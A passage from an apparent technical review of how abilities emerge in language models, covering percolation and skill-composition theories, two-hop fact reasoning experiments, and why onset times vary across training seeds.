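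To see how strong this guarantee is, suppose that a share *ρ* of the skills each had mistakes on more than a share *ε* of their texts. These skills would account for at least *x* = *ρε*/*θ* of the links from the faulty texts, although chance would give them only *ρ*. In a very large collection of texts, this almost certainly can't happen if

$$k\theta\left[x\log_2\frac{x}{\rho}+(1-x)\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-\rho}\right]>-\theta\log_2\theta-(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)$$

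The right-hand side measures how many ways there are to choose the faulty texts, and the left-hand side measures how unlikely such an imbalance is for any one choice. If each text needs eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, then for at least 80% of the skills, it makes mistakes on no more than 31% of the texts that need that skill. If the model makes mistakes on 5% of texts, this limit falls to 17%. The model may do much worse on the remaining skills, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular skill.

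The same argument works for combinations of skills. Joining the texts in random pairs makes each joined text about twice as likely to contain a mistake and gives it 2*k* random skills, which form *k* random pairs. Halving the excess loss therefore makes the guarantee for pairs of skills as good as the earlier guarantee for single skills. By the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, this takes about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. Another tenfold increase in both gives the same guarantee for groups of four. With 10,000 skills there are more than 10<sup>27</sup> possible groups of eight, so a model trained on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens can't have encountered most of them.

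The argument assumes most of the generalisation, though. The scaling law describes loss on held-out text, which already contains new combinations of skills. The argument shows that low loss on such text requires competence with most combinations, but it doesn't explain how a network gains that competence. It also predicts gradual improvement, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

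The assumption that skills are mixed at random is also questionable. Organic chemistry skills, for example, mostly occur together, so a model could make many of its mistakes in that subject and do well elsewhere. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science and news, but their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each cluster.

### When the dataset itself percolates

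*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses percolation to explain where separate skills might come from. Each possible input is a point on a high-dimensional lattice, and a link joins two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer at both. A cluster is a set of inputs that a network can handle with one function. The control variable *p* is the share of neighbouring pairs that are linked.

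Below the threshold, the data consist of many separate clusters, which act like the quanta in Michaud and colleagues' quantization model. At the threshold, the number of clusters of size *s* is proportional to *s*<sup>−5/2</sup>. Brill concludes that the size of the *k*th largest cluster is proportional to *k*<sup>−2</sup>, which would match the quantization model with *α* = 1. Brill expects similar scaling below the threshold, although very large clusters are much rarer there.

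The step from sizes to ranks seems to be wrong. Brill ranks each cluster by the share of points that lie in larger clusters, which falls like *s*<sup>−1/2</sup>. But a cluster's rank should depend on the number of larger clusters, which falls like *s*<sup>−3/2</sup>, so the size of the *k*th largest should be proportional to *k*<sup>−2/3</sup>. The sum of these sizes grows without limit, but the quantization model requires a finite sum. Separate clusters are still a plausible picture of skills, but their power law needs a different derivation.

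Above the threshold, one cluster dominates, and the network has to approximate a single complicated function. If the cluster has dimension *d*, dividing it into *N* cells makes each cell about *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup> wide. If the network fits a linear function in each cell, the squared error shrinks like the fourth power of the width. The loss then falls smoothly, like *N*<sup>−4/*d*</sup>, and there are no separate skills that could jump.

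Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson set *p* to the threshold and add a hierarchy of hidden variables that determine the right answer at each point. They use this data to test methods for reading a network's internal activity, not to study abilities that appear suddenly.

The entity-property model of Lubana and colleagues shares little with these models beyond the mathematics of random graphs:

| | Lubana and colleagues | Arora and Goyal | Brill |
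|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Entities and properties | Skills and texts | Possible inputs |
| A link means | The pair appeared in training | The text requires the skill | One function works for both neighbours |
| What varies | The share of pairs seen, which grows during training | The share of texts with mistakes, which falls as models grow | The share of neighbours with a link, which is a fixed property of the task |
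| Role of a giant cluster | It lets the network infer unseen pairs | None | It replaces many separate skills with one function |

Evidence for one of these models is therefore not evidence for another. In the entity-property model, a network can cross the threshold during training and gain an ability. Training can't move a task across Brill's threshold. For tasks beyond that threshold, there are fewer reasons to expect jumps.

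### Power laws without separate skills

A smooth power law can also arise from the way a network produces probabilities. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) studies a toy model whose loss falls as a power law in training time, with exponent 1/3, even when the data contain no power law. This happens because of the softmax, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities, when the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few options. Without the softmax, the toy model's loss follows a power law only if the data contain one.

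Averaging can hide even a percolation transition. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a model can combine *m* skills if paths in a random graph connect them all. If the giant component contains a share *γ* of the skills, the probability that all *m* are connected is at least *γ*<sup>*m*</sup>, which rises sharply above the percolation threshold when *m* is large. But a test that mixes tasks of different difficulty averages several such curves, so the overall score rises more smoothly.

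A smooth fall in total loss is therefore not evidence for or against a jump in a given skill. To find out, researchers need to measure that skill separately, at checkpoints close enough together to distinguish a jump from a steady climb.

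## Does reasoning across facts need a minimum density of connections?

Much useful knowledge comes from combining facts. If A's mother is B and B was born in C, then A's mother was born in C. Researchers call "Where was A's mother born?" a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts, joined here by B, the bridge entity. Several groups have found that small transformers learn to answer such questions much more readily when the training data contain many two-hop examples for each single fact. This looks like a minimum density of connections, so these experiments are probably the closest to a test of percolation on knowledge that resembles the real world.

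### The ratio of combined examples to single facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built an artificial body of knowledge with 2,000 entities. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied token learning.) Each entity has 20 facts, each linking it to a random other entity through one of 200 relations. The network trained on all 40,000 single facts and on a sample of two-hop combinations, which join two facts through a shared "bridge" entity. For these combinations, it had to give the final answer immediately, without writing down the bridge entity. During training, 5% of the facts appeared only on their own, never in a combination.

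The ratio *φ* is the number of combined training examples divided by the number of single facts they draw on. At *φ* = 7.2, after about 14,000 steps, the network answered over 99% of its training examples correctly but at most 9.2% of new combinations. It needed about 50 times as many steps to get nearly all the new combinations right, a clear case of grokking. At *φ* = 18, it reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Accuracy on combinations of two standalone facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

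Wang and colleagues report that learning is slower at lower ratios, but they don't state a threshold. Later papers credit them with one, which one paper puts at about 3.6 and another at about 5.4. Both numbers are low values among the ratios that Wang and colleagues tested. If a lower ratio only slows learning, any apparent minimum also depends on when the experimenter stops training.

The ratio *φ* is also hard to interpret because several other quantities change with it. Each fact in this body of knowledge can continue in about 19 ways, so the network trains on a fraction *φ*/19 of all possible combinations. *φ* is also the average number of times a fact serves as the second hop in training. With random sampling, a fraction of about *e*<sup>−*φ*</sup> of the facts never serves as the second hop.

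| Ratio *φ* | Possible combinations in training | Facts never used as a second hop | Facts to store by memorising, relative to the general solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 61% | 0.75 |
| 3.6 | 19% | 2.7% | 2.3 |
| 7.2 | 38% | 0.07% | 4.1 |
| 18 | 95% | 0% | 9.5 |

The last column follows the explanation that Wang and colleagues prefer. A network that memorises has to store every fact and every combined example, or 1 + *φ* items per fact. A network that has learned to combine facts needs at most two copies of each fact, one in its lower layers for the first hop and one in its upper layers for the second. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, favours the solution that stores less, and the advantage grows with *φ*. Stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner, which supports this explanation. It accounts for the effect of the ratio without relying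 on connectivity.

### Raising the ratio in Wikipedia questions

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried to produce the same effect with 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Its ratio is about 0.5, or one combined question for every two facts. They used a language model to generate more facts and questions, then trained a small transformer from scratch.

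For composition, which chains facts as in the example of A's mother, they went from 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions, or 6.25 questions per fact. For comparison, which asks, for instance, whether two places are in the same country, they went from 120 facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions, or 8 questions per fact.

The 95–100% accuracy in the paper's abstract applies to comparison. With the extra data, comparison accuracy on standalone facts rose from 59% to 96%. Composition accuracy reached 93% on new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combined questions, but on standalone facts it rose only from 3% to 7%. Wang and colleagues had found the same contrast in their artificial data. Their explanation is that a network can look up both facts of a comparison in parallel in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each.

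The extra data helped, but these results can't be used to locate a threshold. Abramov and colleagues report no ratios between 0.5 and the final values, and they raised the number of facts at least fourfold along with the ratio. A network trained on 5,000 questions might do better than one trained on 100, whatever the ratio. A proper test would keep the 800 facts and vary only the number of questions.

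### A connected fact can still be unusable

The failure on standalone facts is a problem for any account based on connectivity alone, because these facts are links like any others and the network has learned them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the failure depends on the position of the standalone fact. In the same artificial set-up, at a ratio of 7.2, accuracy eventually exceeded 80% when only the first hop was a standalone fact, but stayed near zero when the second hop was.

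Zhang and colleagues propose that the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers have to look up what follows from it. When the network learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers do the whole lookup and the upper layers only pass on the answer. The upper layers therefore never learn facts that appear only in isolation. When the researchers trained the upper layers directly on these facts, without any new combined examples, accuracy on the combined questions improved substantially.

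They also tried a looped transformer, which runs the same four layers twice, so that whatever the layers learn for the first hop is available for the second. These are its accuracies, with the standard network for comparison:

| Network and data | No standalone facts | First hop standalone | Second hop standalone | Both standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, artificial | 100% | over 80% | near 0% | near 0% |
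| Looped GPT-style, artificial | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Looped Llama-style, artificial | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| Looped GPT-style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Looped Llama-style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

(An appendix puts the looped network with eight layers at only about 80% and 60% for the first-hop and both-hop cases on artificial data. The higher figures may come from a deeper version, since adding layers helped.)

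The looped and standard networks trained on the same facts and the same combined examples and differed only in architecture, so the missing ability can't have been due to missing connections. Writing out the bridge entity also removes most of the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that reached nearly 100% on pairs of standalone facts by training on examples that included this intermediate step. The limits in this section therefore apply mainly to answers a model gives without visible reasoning.

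The results from Wikidata, a real knowledge base, show that a high two-hop ratio doesn't require knowledge that is dense throughout. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 well-connected people from Wikidata5M and kept them, their neighbours and all the facts among them. After filtering, this gave a two-hop ratio of 9.6 combined examples per fact, which they reduced to 7.2. Yet they report 16,184 facts for 14,995 entities, barely more than one fact per entity. Abramov and colleagues prove that in a large random network, the two-hop ratio can't exceed the average number of facts per entity. The Wikidata sample exceeds this limit almost ninefold because so many of its paths run through a few hubs. Zhang and colleagues trained only at 7.2, so their results don't show whether a lower ratio would have been enough.

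### Chains that never appear whole

The clearest report of a sharp threshold concerns a different ratio. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) invented chains of letters in which each letter's value follows from the one before, so that B might always be A plus 1. They trained a network on short fragments of a chain, mixed with irrelevant letters, and then tested it on the full chain, which it had never seen.

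Without an example in the prompt, the network almost always failed. It could calculate the next value but could not identify which letter came next. With one worked example of the full chain, accuracy rose sharply. Accuracy depended on the length of the fragments divided by the length of the chain. The network did poorly when this ratio was below 0.3 and came close to perfect at 0.3 or above, which for a chain of ten letters means fragments of at least three.

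Yin and Wang used a three-layer transformer for most experiments and found the same pattern in networks the size of GPT-2-small (12 layers) and GPT-2-large (36 layers). This is good evidence that the threshold isn't peculiar to one tiny network, although the larger ones trained on the same artificial chains. The exact value of 0.3 is less certain because the chain lengths they list (5, 10 and 15) and the fragment lengths (2, 3, 4 and 6) give few ratios to compare near the threshold.

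Percolation can't explain this threshold, because two-letter fragments already supply every link in the chain. The network's nearly perfect accuracy on individual values suggests that it had learned those links. Yin and Wang's explanation is that longer fragments make the training data more similar to the worked example, so the network can copy the order of the example's letters. That order is a large part of what the network would otherwise have to work out by joining fragments.

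### Where clusters do matter

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives connectivity a more direct role. In its two-hop task, the first two of three input tokens determine a hidden token, which together with the third token determines the answer. The network is trained only on complete examples, without being shown the hidden token or any single fact. It can still learn that two different opening pairs are interchangeable if they give the same answer when followed by the same third token.

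Chang and colleagues define a substitution graph, which links two inputs if swapping interchangeable parts turns one into the other. An unseen input is covered if a path joins it to a training example. For each hidden token, the training examples form a bipartite graph by linking beginnings to third tokens, just as sentences link entities to properties in the experiment by Lubana and colleagues. With 50 tokens and the 70% of single facts that Chang and colleagues allowed in training, each hidden token has about 35 beginnings and 35 third tokens. Large clusters should therefore appear at about 35 examples per hidden token, or 1,750 in total.

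With 5,000 examples, the training data covered every test input in the allowed range, but coverage through a single coincidence was not enough in practice. With 10,000 examples, the network learned inputs with several independent pieces of evidence much sooner than those with the weakest evidence, which still lagged after up to 50,000 passes through the data. Performance on inputs outside the covered set stayed at chance.

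One matching answer is weak evidence that two beginnings are interchangeable. Two beginnings with different hidden tokens still give the same answer about once in 50 times, and there are about 49 times as many such pairs as interchangeable ones. So if two beginnings have only one third token in common and give the same answer with it, they are interchangeable about half the time. If they have two in common and give the same answer with both, they are interchangeable about 98% of the time.

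Requiring more evidence also changes how the amount of data should grow. With *n* tokens and *N* random examples, two interchangeable beginnings share about *np*² third tokens on average, where *p* = *N*/*n*³. The chance that they share at least *k* is roughly (*np*²)<sup>*k*</sup> while this is small. Large clusters form when each beginning has about one such partner among *n* candidates, which gives

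$$N\propto n^{\,5/2-1/(2k)}$$

The exponent is 2 for one shared token and 2.25 for two. An exponent of 2 would not be evidence for percolation, because the network has to encounter each of the about *n*² single facts at least once anyway, but a higher exponent would be more informative. Chang and colleagues prove how the data needed for perfect accuracy must grow with *n*, and their measurements agreed with the proof for transformers from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters and for Mamba, a different architecture.

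They also found that a successful network gives interchangeable beginnings similar internal representations, and that these clusters are tighter where the evidence is stronger. Such grouping could let a network use a large cluster without following a long chain of links each time. This makes a percolation account more plausible, though one in which a link needs repeated evidence.

### What would identify percolation?

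Changing *φ* changes how many combinations the model trains on but not the network of facts, so a threshold in *φ* is not by itself a percolation threshold. The ratio of all possible combinations to single facts is the average number of facts that continue from the end of a given fact. In a random network, chains can go on indefinitely once this number exceeds 1. In the data of Wang and colleagues, it is 20 at every value of *φ*, because the training set always includes all the single facts.

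A second problem is that the two-hop studies of Wang, Abramov, Zhang and Chang and their colleagues reuse a fixed set of data. Lubana and colleagues instead generated new sentences at every step, so links accumulated during training. At *φ* = 7.2, Wang and colleagues' network had fitted its data after about 23 passes but needed more than 1,000 to generalise. It had already learned the single facts and received no new ones in between, so a newly connected graph of facts can't explain the delay.

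Repetition can even reduce accuracy. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on paths through artificial graphs and found that accuracy first rose and then fell, in one case from 97% to 83%, as the networks began to skip intermediate nodes. Their evidence from natural text is limited to stories that a language model wrote from an artificial graph and to one small network trained on real documents. They did not test a density threshold.

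One way to look for percolation is to change the size of the graph. If only the number of properties grows in an entity-property graph, the number of links at onset should grow with the square root of the number of properties. If all the nodes are of one kind, percolation predicts onset at a fixed number of links per node. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities at *φ* = 9, the delay between fitting and generalising, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same. This result is compatible with a fixed density, but their storage argument also predicts it.

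Rewiring is a stronger test, because it changes which facts connect while keeping their number fixed. Roy and Saparov (2025) came close to this test in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*. They trained transformers to judge whether a path leads from one node to another, and found that splitting a graph into more separate chains made the task harder. But splitting also changes the examples, because it leaves fewer connected pairs. A single chain of 100 nodes has 4,950, while 20 chains of five have only 200. Grids with more dimensions were also harder to learn, even though every grid is connected.

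A cleaner test could use one class of Lubana and colleagues' language, with 90 entities, 1,800 properties and about 800 known entity-property pairs, twice the threshold. If the known pairs are spread at random, paths through them connect about 33% of all possible pairs. If they are confined to three separate groups of 30 entities and 600 properties each, each entity has about the same number of known properties as before, but only about 11% of possible pairs are connected. Adding two known pairs to join the large clusters in the three groups would bring the figure back to about 33%.

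A sharp rise in accuracy on unseen pairs after those two additions would be hard to explain without percolation. The results of Chang and colleagues suggest that accuracy wouldn't rise sharply, because a single link is weak evidence, and that the groups would need several shared properties before the network treated them as one class. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published as of December 2026.

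## When a language model gains an ability suddenly, what sets the moment?

A percolation account links the sudden gain of an ability to the training data. If the data alone determined when this happens, networks with the same design and training data should gain an ability at about the same time. Researchers can test this by repeating a training run with different random seeds. Some abilities appear at nearly the same time across runs, while others appear at times scattered over much of training, and in some runs never appear.

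### One model size, two outcomes

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained up to 250 copies of the same network on the same task, changing only the random seed. Near the size at which an ability appears, the runs often split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between.

| Task | Networks | Seeds per setting | How the runs split |
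|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on at most 35 digits | 1 to 12 layers, or 1 to 12 attention heads per layer | 200 | Low and high accuracy at many sizes |
| Counting through 60 numbers after training on at most 30 | 1 to 8 layers, or 1 to 16 heads per layer | 250 | Low and high accuracy at many sizes |
| MMLU exam questions | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 80 | At 0.5 billion, near 0% or at least 25% |
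| Turning statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 | At six layers, mostly 100%, some 0% |

Training from scratch would have cost too much, so for the MMLU runs Zhao and colleagues took a trained model, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split, while all runs of the larger model scored around or above chance. A score near 0% meant that the model did not answer in the required format, so the split mostly reflects whether a run learned that format.

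Larger networks are more likely to succeed, and the probability can rise gradually even when a graph shows a jump. Suppose that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five increasing sizes. The average score then climbs steadily, but the median run fails at the second size and succeeds at the fourth. A researcher who trains one model per size would have a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, at a size that depends on luck. The 2022 graphs that started the debate over sudden abilities had one model per size.

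All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the split, because Zhao and colleagues also found it when they scored each sum by the highest loss on any of its tokens. The loss on MMLU was split too, although the loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump across seeds.

Some changes with size were abrupt. On the addition task, no run succeeded at the smallest sizes, and a group of successful runs appeared suddenly at two heads per layer, or at three layers. On the counting task, one-layer networks never handled the longer sequences, however wide they were. Networks seem to need a minimum size to succeed, but it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

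A run can fail because the model has learned a wrong rule, rather than because it is slow to learn the right one. Turning "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question requires moving "does" to the front. The question examples in the training data are also consistent with a wrong rule, which moves whichever auxiliary verb comes first. The runs that scored 0% had learned that rule and applied it consistently, so there is no reason to expect more of the same training to correct them.

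### Ten runs, many different moments

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the moment of onset during training, using the ten Pythia runs at each size from 14 to 410 million parameters. They gave each checkpoint a single prompt and defined onset as the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable. Their four tasks were copying a string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification. In the last task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the recipient's name.

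On the copying prompt, every run with a model of at least 160 million parameters eventually succeeded, while some runs with smaller models never did. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. Even small models learned word completion fairly early. Indirect object identification was much harder, and most runs at around 124 million parameters still hadn't learned it.

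The probability of the correct token also rose abruptly. In one 410-million-parameter run, it stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 from one checkpoint to the next. This is good evidence against a scoring artefact, but the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens of text, so the rise could have been gradual within that interval.

Using one prompt per task also makes the onset times look more precise than they are. Baherwani and colleagues found that onset varied between prompts for the same task, and only seven of the ten largest models succeeded on every copying prompt tested. On average, two copying prompts shared about 6 of their 16 most important attention heads, compared with one or two expected by chance. The models therefore seem to use some of the same heads for different prompts, but some of the variation in onset between seeds may come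 from the wording of a single prompt.

The ten runs differ in more than their random starting weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released 45 of these 50 runs, explains that each seed also changes how the training program shuffles documents and packs them into sequences, so every run uses the same text in a different order.

The order of the training examples probably doesn't explain the scatter between runs. If an ability needs *k* examples that arrive at random, the time at which the *k*th arrives varies by a fraction of about 1/√*k*, which is 32% for ten examples and 3% for 1,000. For the roughly 4,025 pairs at the percolation threshold in Lubana and colleagues' invented language, it is less than 2%. Repeated strings and numbered lists are common in ordinary text, so a few chance documents are unlikely to have determined when the Pythia models learned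 to continue them. If the ability appeared at a threshold in the amount of data, the runs would agree much more closely than they do.

### Giving an earlier checkpoint the later attention maps

To find out what changed at onset, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention maps from the checkpoint just after onset into the one before it. For each prompt, an attention head computes a map *S*, which determines how much each position draws on every earlier position, and a list *V* of the content each position supplies. The head's output is the product *SV*. The researchers ran the same prompt through both checkpoints and replaced the earlier checkpoint's *S* with the later one's map, *S*′, so that the output became *S*′*V*, and left everything else in the earlier checkpoint unchanged.

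They tried this on one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much the probability of the correct token rose. Replacing the maps of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. In the copying task, two of these heads had gone from nearly uniform attention to clear patterns. One attended to the previous token, and the other to the token that should be copied.

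The attention maps came from later training, as did the module transplanted between diffusion checkpoints, so the earlier checkpoint did not have the whole ability in hidden form. In copying, a map that connects the last position to the right earlier token nearly determines the answer, whereas the steering that brought out small blue circles in the diffusion experiments mostly repeated what the prompt had asked for. The patching result therefore identifies a missing part, and suggests that the rest of the network could already use the attended information once it was supplied.

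Patching much earlier checkpoints would help show how long the other parts had been ready before onset. Patching the checkpoint immediately before onset can't show this, because by then all the other parts had also nearly finished their training. If the later maps already worked 30,000 steps before onset, attention alone would have been holding the ability back for all that time. If they started working only 1,000 steps before, several parts were probably developing together.

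### Equally common rules, learned at different times

Baherwani and colleagues built a task with a single correct attention map, which natural text lacks. The task, a sparse linear map, turns 16 random input bits into 16 output bits. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For each output, the network has to find the right three input bits among 560 possible combinations.

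A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the outputs one at a time. The loss on each output stayed flat and then dropped. In the one drop examined closely, the attention of two heads narrowed to the correct input bits within about 500 steps. With other random seeds, the model learned the outputs in a different order and at different times.

This is a cleaner test of a data threshold than Pythia. All 16 outputs follow the same kind of rule and occur equally often, so the number of examples can't explain why the network would learn one long before another. Any such gap must come from something in the network or from the randomness of training.

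Baherwani and colleagues also removed the delay without changing the data, by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the correct input bits. The network then learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight of the 16 bits, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but solved the task in under 1,000 with it. The examples must already have contained enough information, and the delay came from learning which bits to attend to.

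An explainer on the same experiments, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), compares attention heads to lottery tickets, each with some chance of developing the needed pattern. Two findings support the comparison. The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the input bits, which is also when the number of possible choices is largest. Adding heads also helped more than enlarging each head, and 128 heads of the smallest possible size learned the linear map quickly. The explainer adds that onset depends heavily on the starting weights, rather than being decided by chance at each step.

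More heads could be one reason larger Pythia models succeed earlier, but those models also differ in depth and width. Depth did not help on the linear map, where networks with eight or twelve layers did not succeed within 10,000 steps.

The starting weights matter in language models too. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models first on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, and then on ordinary text. These models tended to learn to complete repeated words earlier than models that started from random weights, even after allowing for the extra training. They did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier, and the experiment used only four seeds.

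### Why attention can take so long to settle

Zucchet and colleagues derived the length of such a delay for a simpler task. The network receives *T* tokens, each a list of *d* random numbers, and the right answer depends only on the last one. The network has to learn which token matters and what calculation to do on it. Let *w* be its progress on the calculation, and let *a* be the amount by which the attention score of the right token exceeds the others. Both start at zero, and early in training

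$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1+a}{T\sqrt d},\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\frac{w}{T\sqrt d}$$

At first the network spreads its attention evenly, so the right token makes up only 1/*T* of what it takes in, and *w* grows slowly. The attention score has nothing to gain until *w* has grown. After that, better attention speeds up the calculation, a better calculation speeds up attention, and both grow exponentially. The time needed to remove a share *ε* of the initial loss is about

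$$t_\varepsilon=\frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\,T\sqrt d\right)$$

Doubling the length of the sequence slightly more than doubles the wait, and so does quadrupling *d*.

Repetition shortens the wait. If the right token appears *B* times in the sequence, it starts with *B* times as much attention, and the wait is roughly proportional to 1/*B*. Repetition across examples helps for a different reason. Suppose the right token is always the same one in a share *p* of the examples. The network learns the calculation for that token early, which helps it learn where to attend. This divides the wait by √(*p*²*d* + (1 − *p*)²), a 44% reduction when *d* = 64 and *p* = 0.2.

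In ordinary two-layer transformers, the onset time still followed power laws in *T*, *d* and *B*, but with different exponents. The exponent for *d* was 1.29 instead of about 0.5, and it depended on the optimiser, the architecture and details of the task. When the task was to look up a value in a list of pairs, doubling the number of pairs made the onset time almost five times as long. Repetition within a sequence sped up onset by a factor of up to four, and repetition across examples by a factor of up to two. Too much repetition taught the networks shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value, that failed on data without repetition. The theory is therefore useful for predicting which changes will delay onset, but unreliable for predicting the length of the delay in a new model.

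These equations also contain no randomness. Both quantities start at zero, and the "1" in the first equation pushes *w* upwards from the first step, so every run has the same onset. The linear map gives no such push because, as in other odd-or-even tasks, partial progress barely lowers the loss. The network has to amplify any faint traces of the right pattern in its starting weights, and those traces differ between seeds. This could explain why onset times agree for some abilities and vary for others, but it is a conjecture. Testing it would require varying how much partial progress lowers the loss.

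### Abilities that arrive on schedule

The best-known example of a predictable onset is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. After "A B … A", it makes B more likely. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before such heads form is close to

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

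where *B* is now the number of sequences per step and *C* is the number of tokens in each. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. The size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the settings with three seeds each, the onset times agreed closely.

The formula is also evidence against a fixed data threshold, even though onset comes at about the same point across random seeds. According to the formula, raising the number of sequences per step from 4 to 512 multiplies the text used before onset by about 21, whereas a fixed threshold would keep that amount the same. So the number of updates matters as well as the amount of data.

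The data did determine whether the heads formed. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred within a sequence and how often the same token followed it when it did. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the following token was the same at least 30% of the time, but not if it was the same 20% of the time. In natural text, reducing the share of passages with repeated pairs made the heads develop more slowly once they appeared, but had no statistically significant effect on when they appeared. There were few runs, so a moderate effect on timing remains possible.

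Longer sequences made induction heads form earlier in this study but delayed onset in the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues. Aoyama and colleagues explain that longer natural sequences provide more tokens per step and more repeated pairs, which can outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the right token.

Other parts of language models also develop at fairly regular points in training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) shows that heads attending to the previous token formed at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed of the smallest Pythia model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that models of different sizes tended to learn a task fastest after training on similar amounts of text. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier onset that Baherwani and colleagues found in larger models,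 unless the effect of size depends on the task and on how one defines onset.

Van der Wal and colleagues found both kinds of result in the same runs. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests followed a similar course in nearly all seeds, but agreement between seeds on individual answers was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Averages over many questions can look regular while individual answers vary, just as jumps in single skills can be invisible in the total loss.

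A much smaller model also showed a transition at a consistent time. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of the correctly spelled words it generated rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

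Hong and Hong argue that the change can't be a scoring artefact because several continuous measures change together. This argument is weaker than it looks. All the measures come from the same generated text, and by default the program always chose the most probable character, so a small shift in the probabilities can change the text abruptly. The study also covers only one design and one small dataset, and it doesn't connect the change to anything inside the network.

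| What appears | Seeds | Do the onset times agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Small blue circles, with steering or exaggerated prompts | 5 | Yes, about step 6,000 |
| Small blue circles, with ordinary prompts | 5 | No, some runs fail |
| Induction heads in small GPT-2 models | 3 | Yes |
| Words in generated Shakespeare | 5 | Yes |
| Copying a string in Pythia | 10 per size | No, and some small models fail |
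| Individual outputs of the sparse linear map | Several | No |

### A threshold in the data and a search in the network

The results leave room for a mixed explanation, in which the data have to pass a threshold before an ability is learnable, and the network then takes a variable time to find a circuit that uses them. (A circuit is a set of heads and other parts that together carry out a task.) Suppose the data are sufficient from step *t*<sub>0</sub>, and the further delay varies between seeds with mean *m*. If the delay follows the simplest waiting-time distribution, the share of runs that have the ability by step *t* is

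$$P(t)=1-e^{-(t-t_0)/m}$$

With *t*<sub>0</sub> = 10,000 and *m* = 60,000, the average onset is at step 70,000, and 11% of runs still lack the ability when training ends at step 143,000. If a larger network has four times as many useful starting points and *m* falls to 15,000, the average onset is at step 25,000 and nearly every run gains the ability. This matches the pattern in Pythia and also produces the gradual change in odds that Zhao and colleagues describe. The formula doesn't cover runs that settle on a wrong rule.

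Under this explanation, the earliest onsets among many seeds should indicate the data threshold, while the average onset mostly reflects the search. Changing the number of heads should move the average but not the earliest possible onset. Ten seeds per size are too few to estimate that limit well. Zucchet and colleagues also showed that sequence length and repetition change how long the search takes, so the two influences are not fully separate.

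The diffusion experiments suggest another possibility, that the Pythia models became able to copy strings at similar times but started copying in response to this prompt only later, at scattered times. Park and colleagues propose that hidden capabilities arise "suddenly and consistently", and their five runs differed far more when tested with ordinary prompts than with interventions. The Pythia onset times all come from ordinary prompts. One could give every checkpoint the same brief training on a few copying examples and see whether the onset times move closer together. If they remained scattered, the delay would more likely come from building the ability itself.

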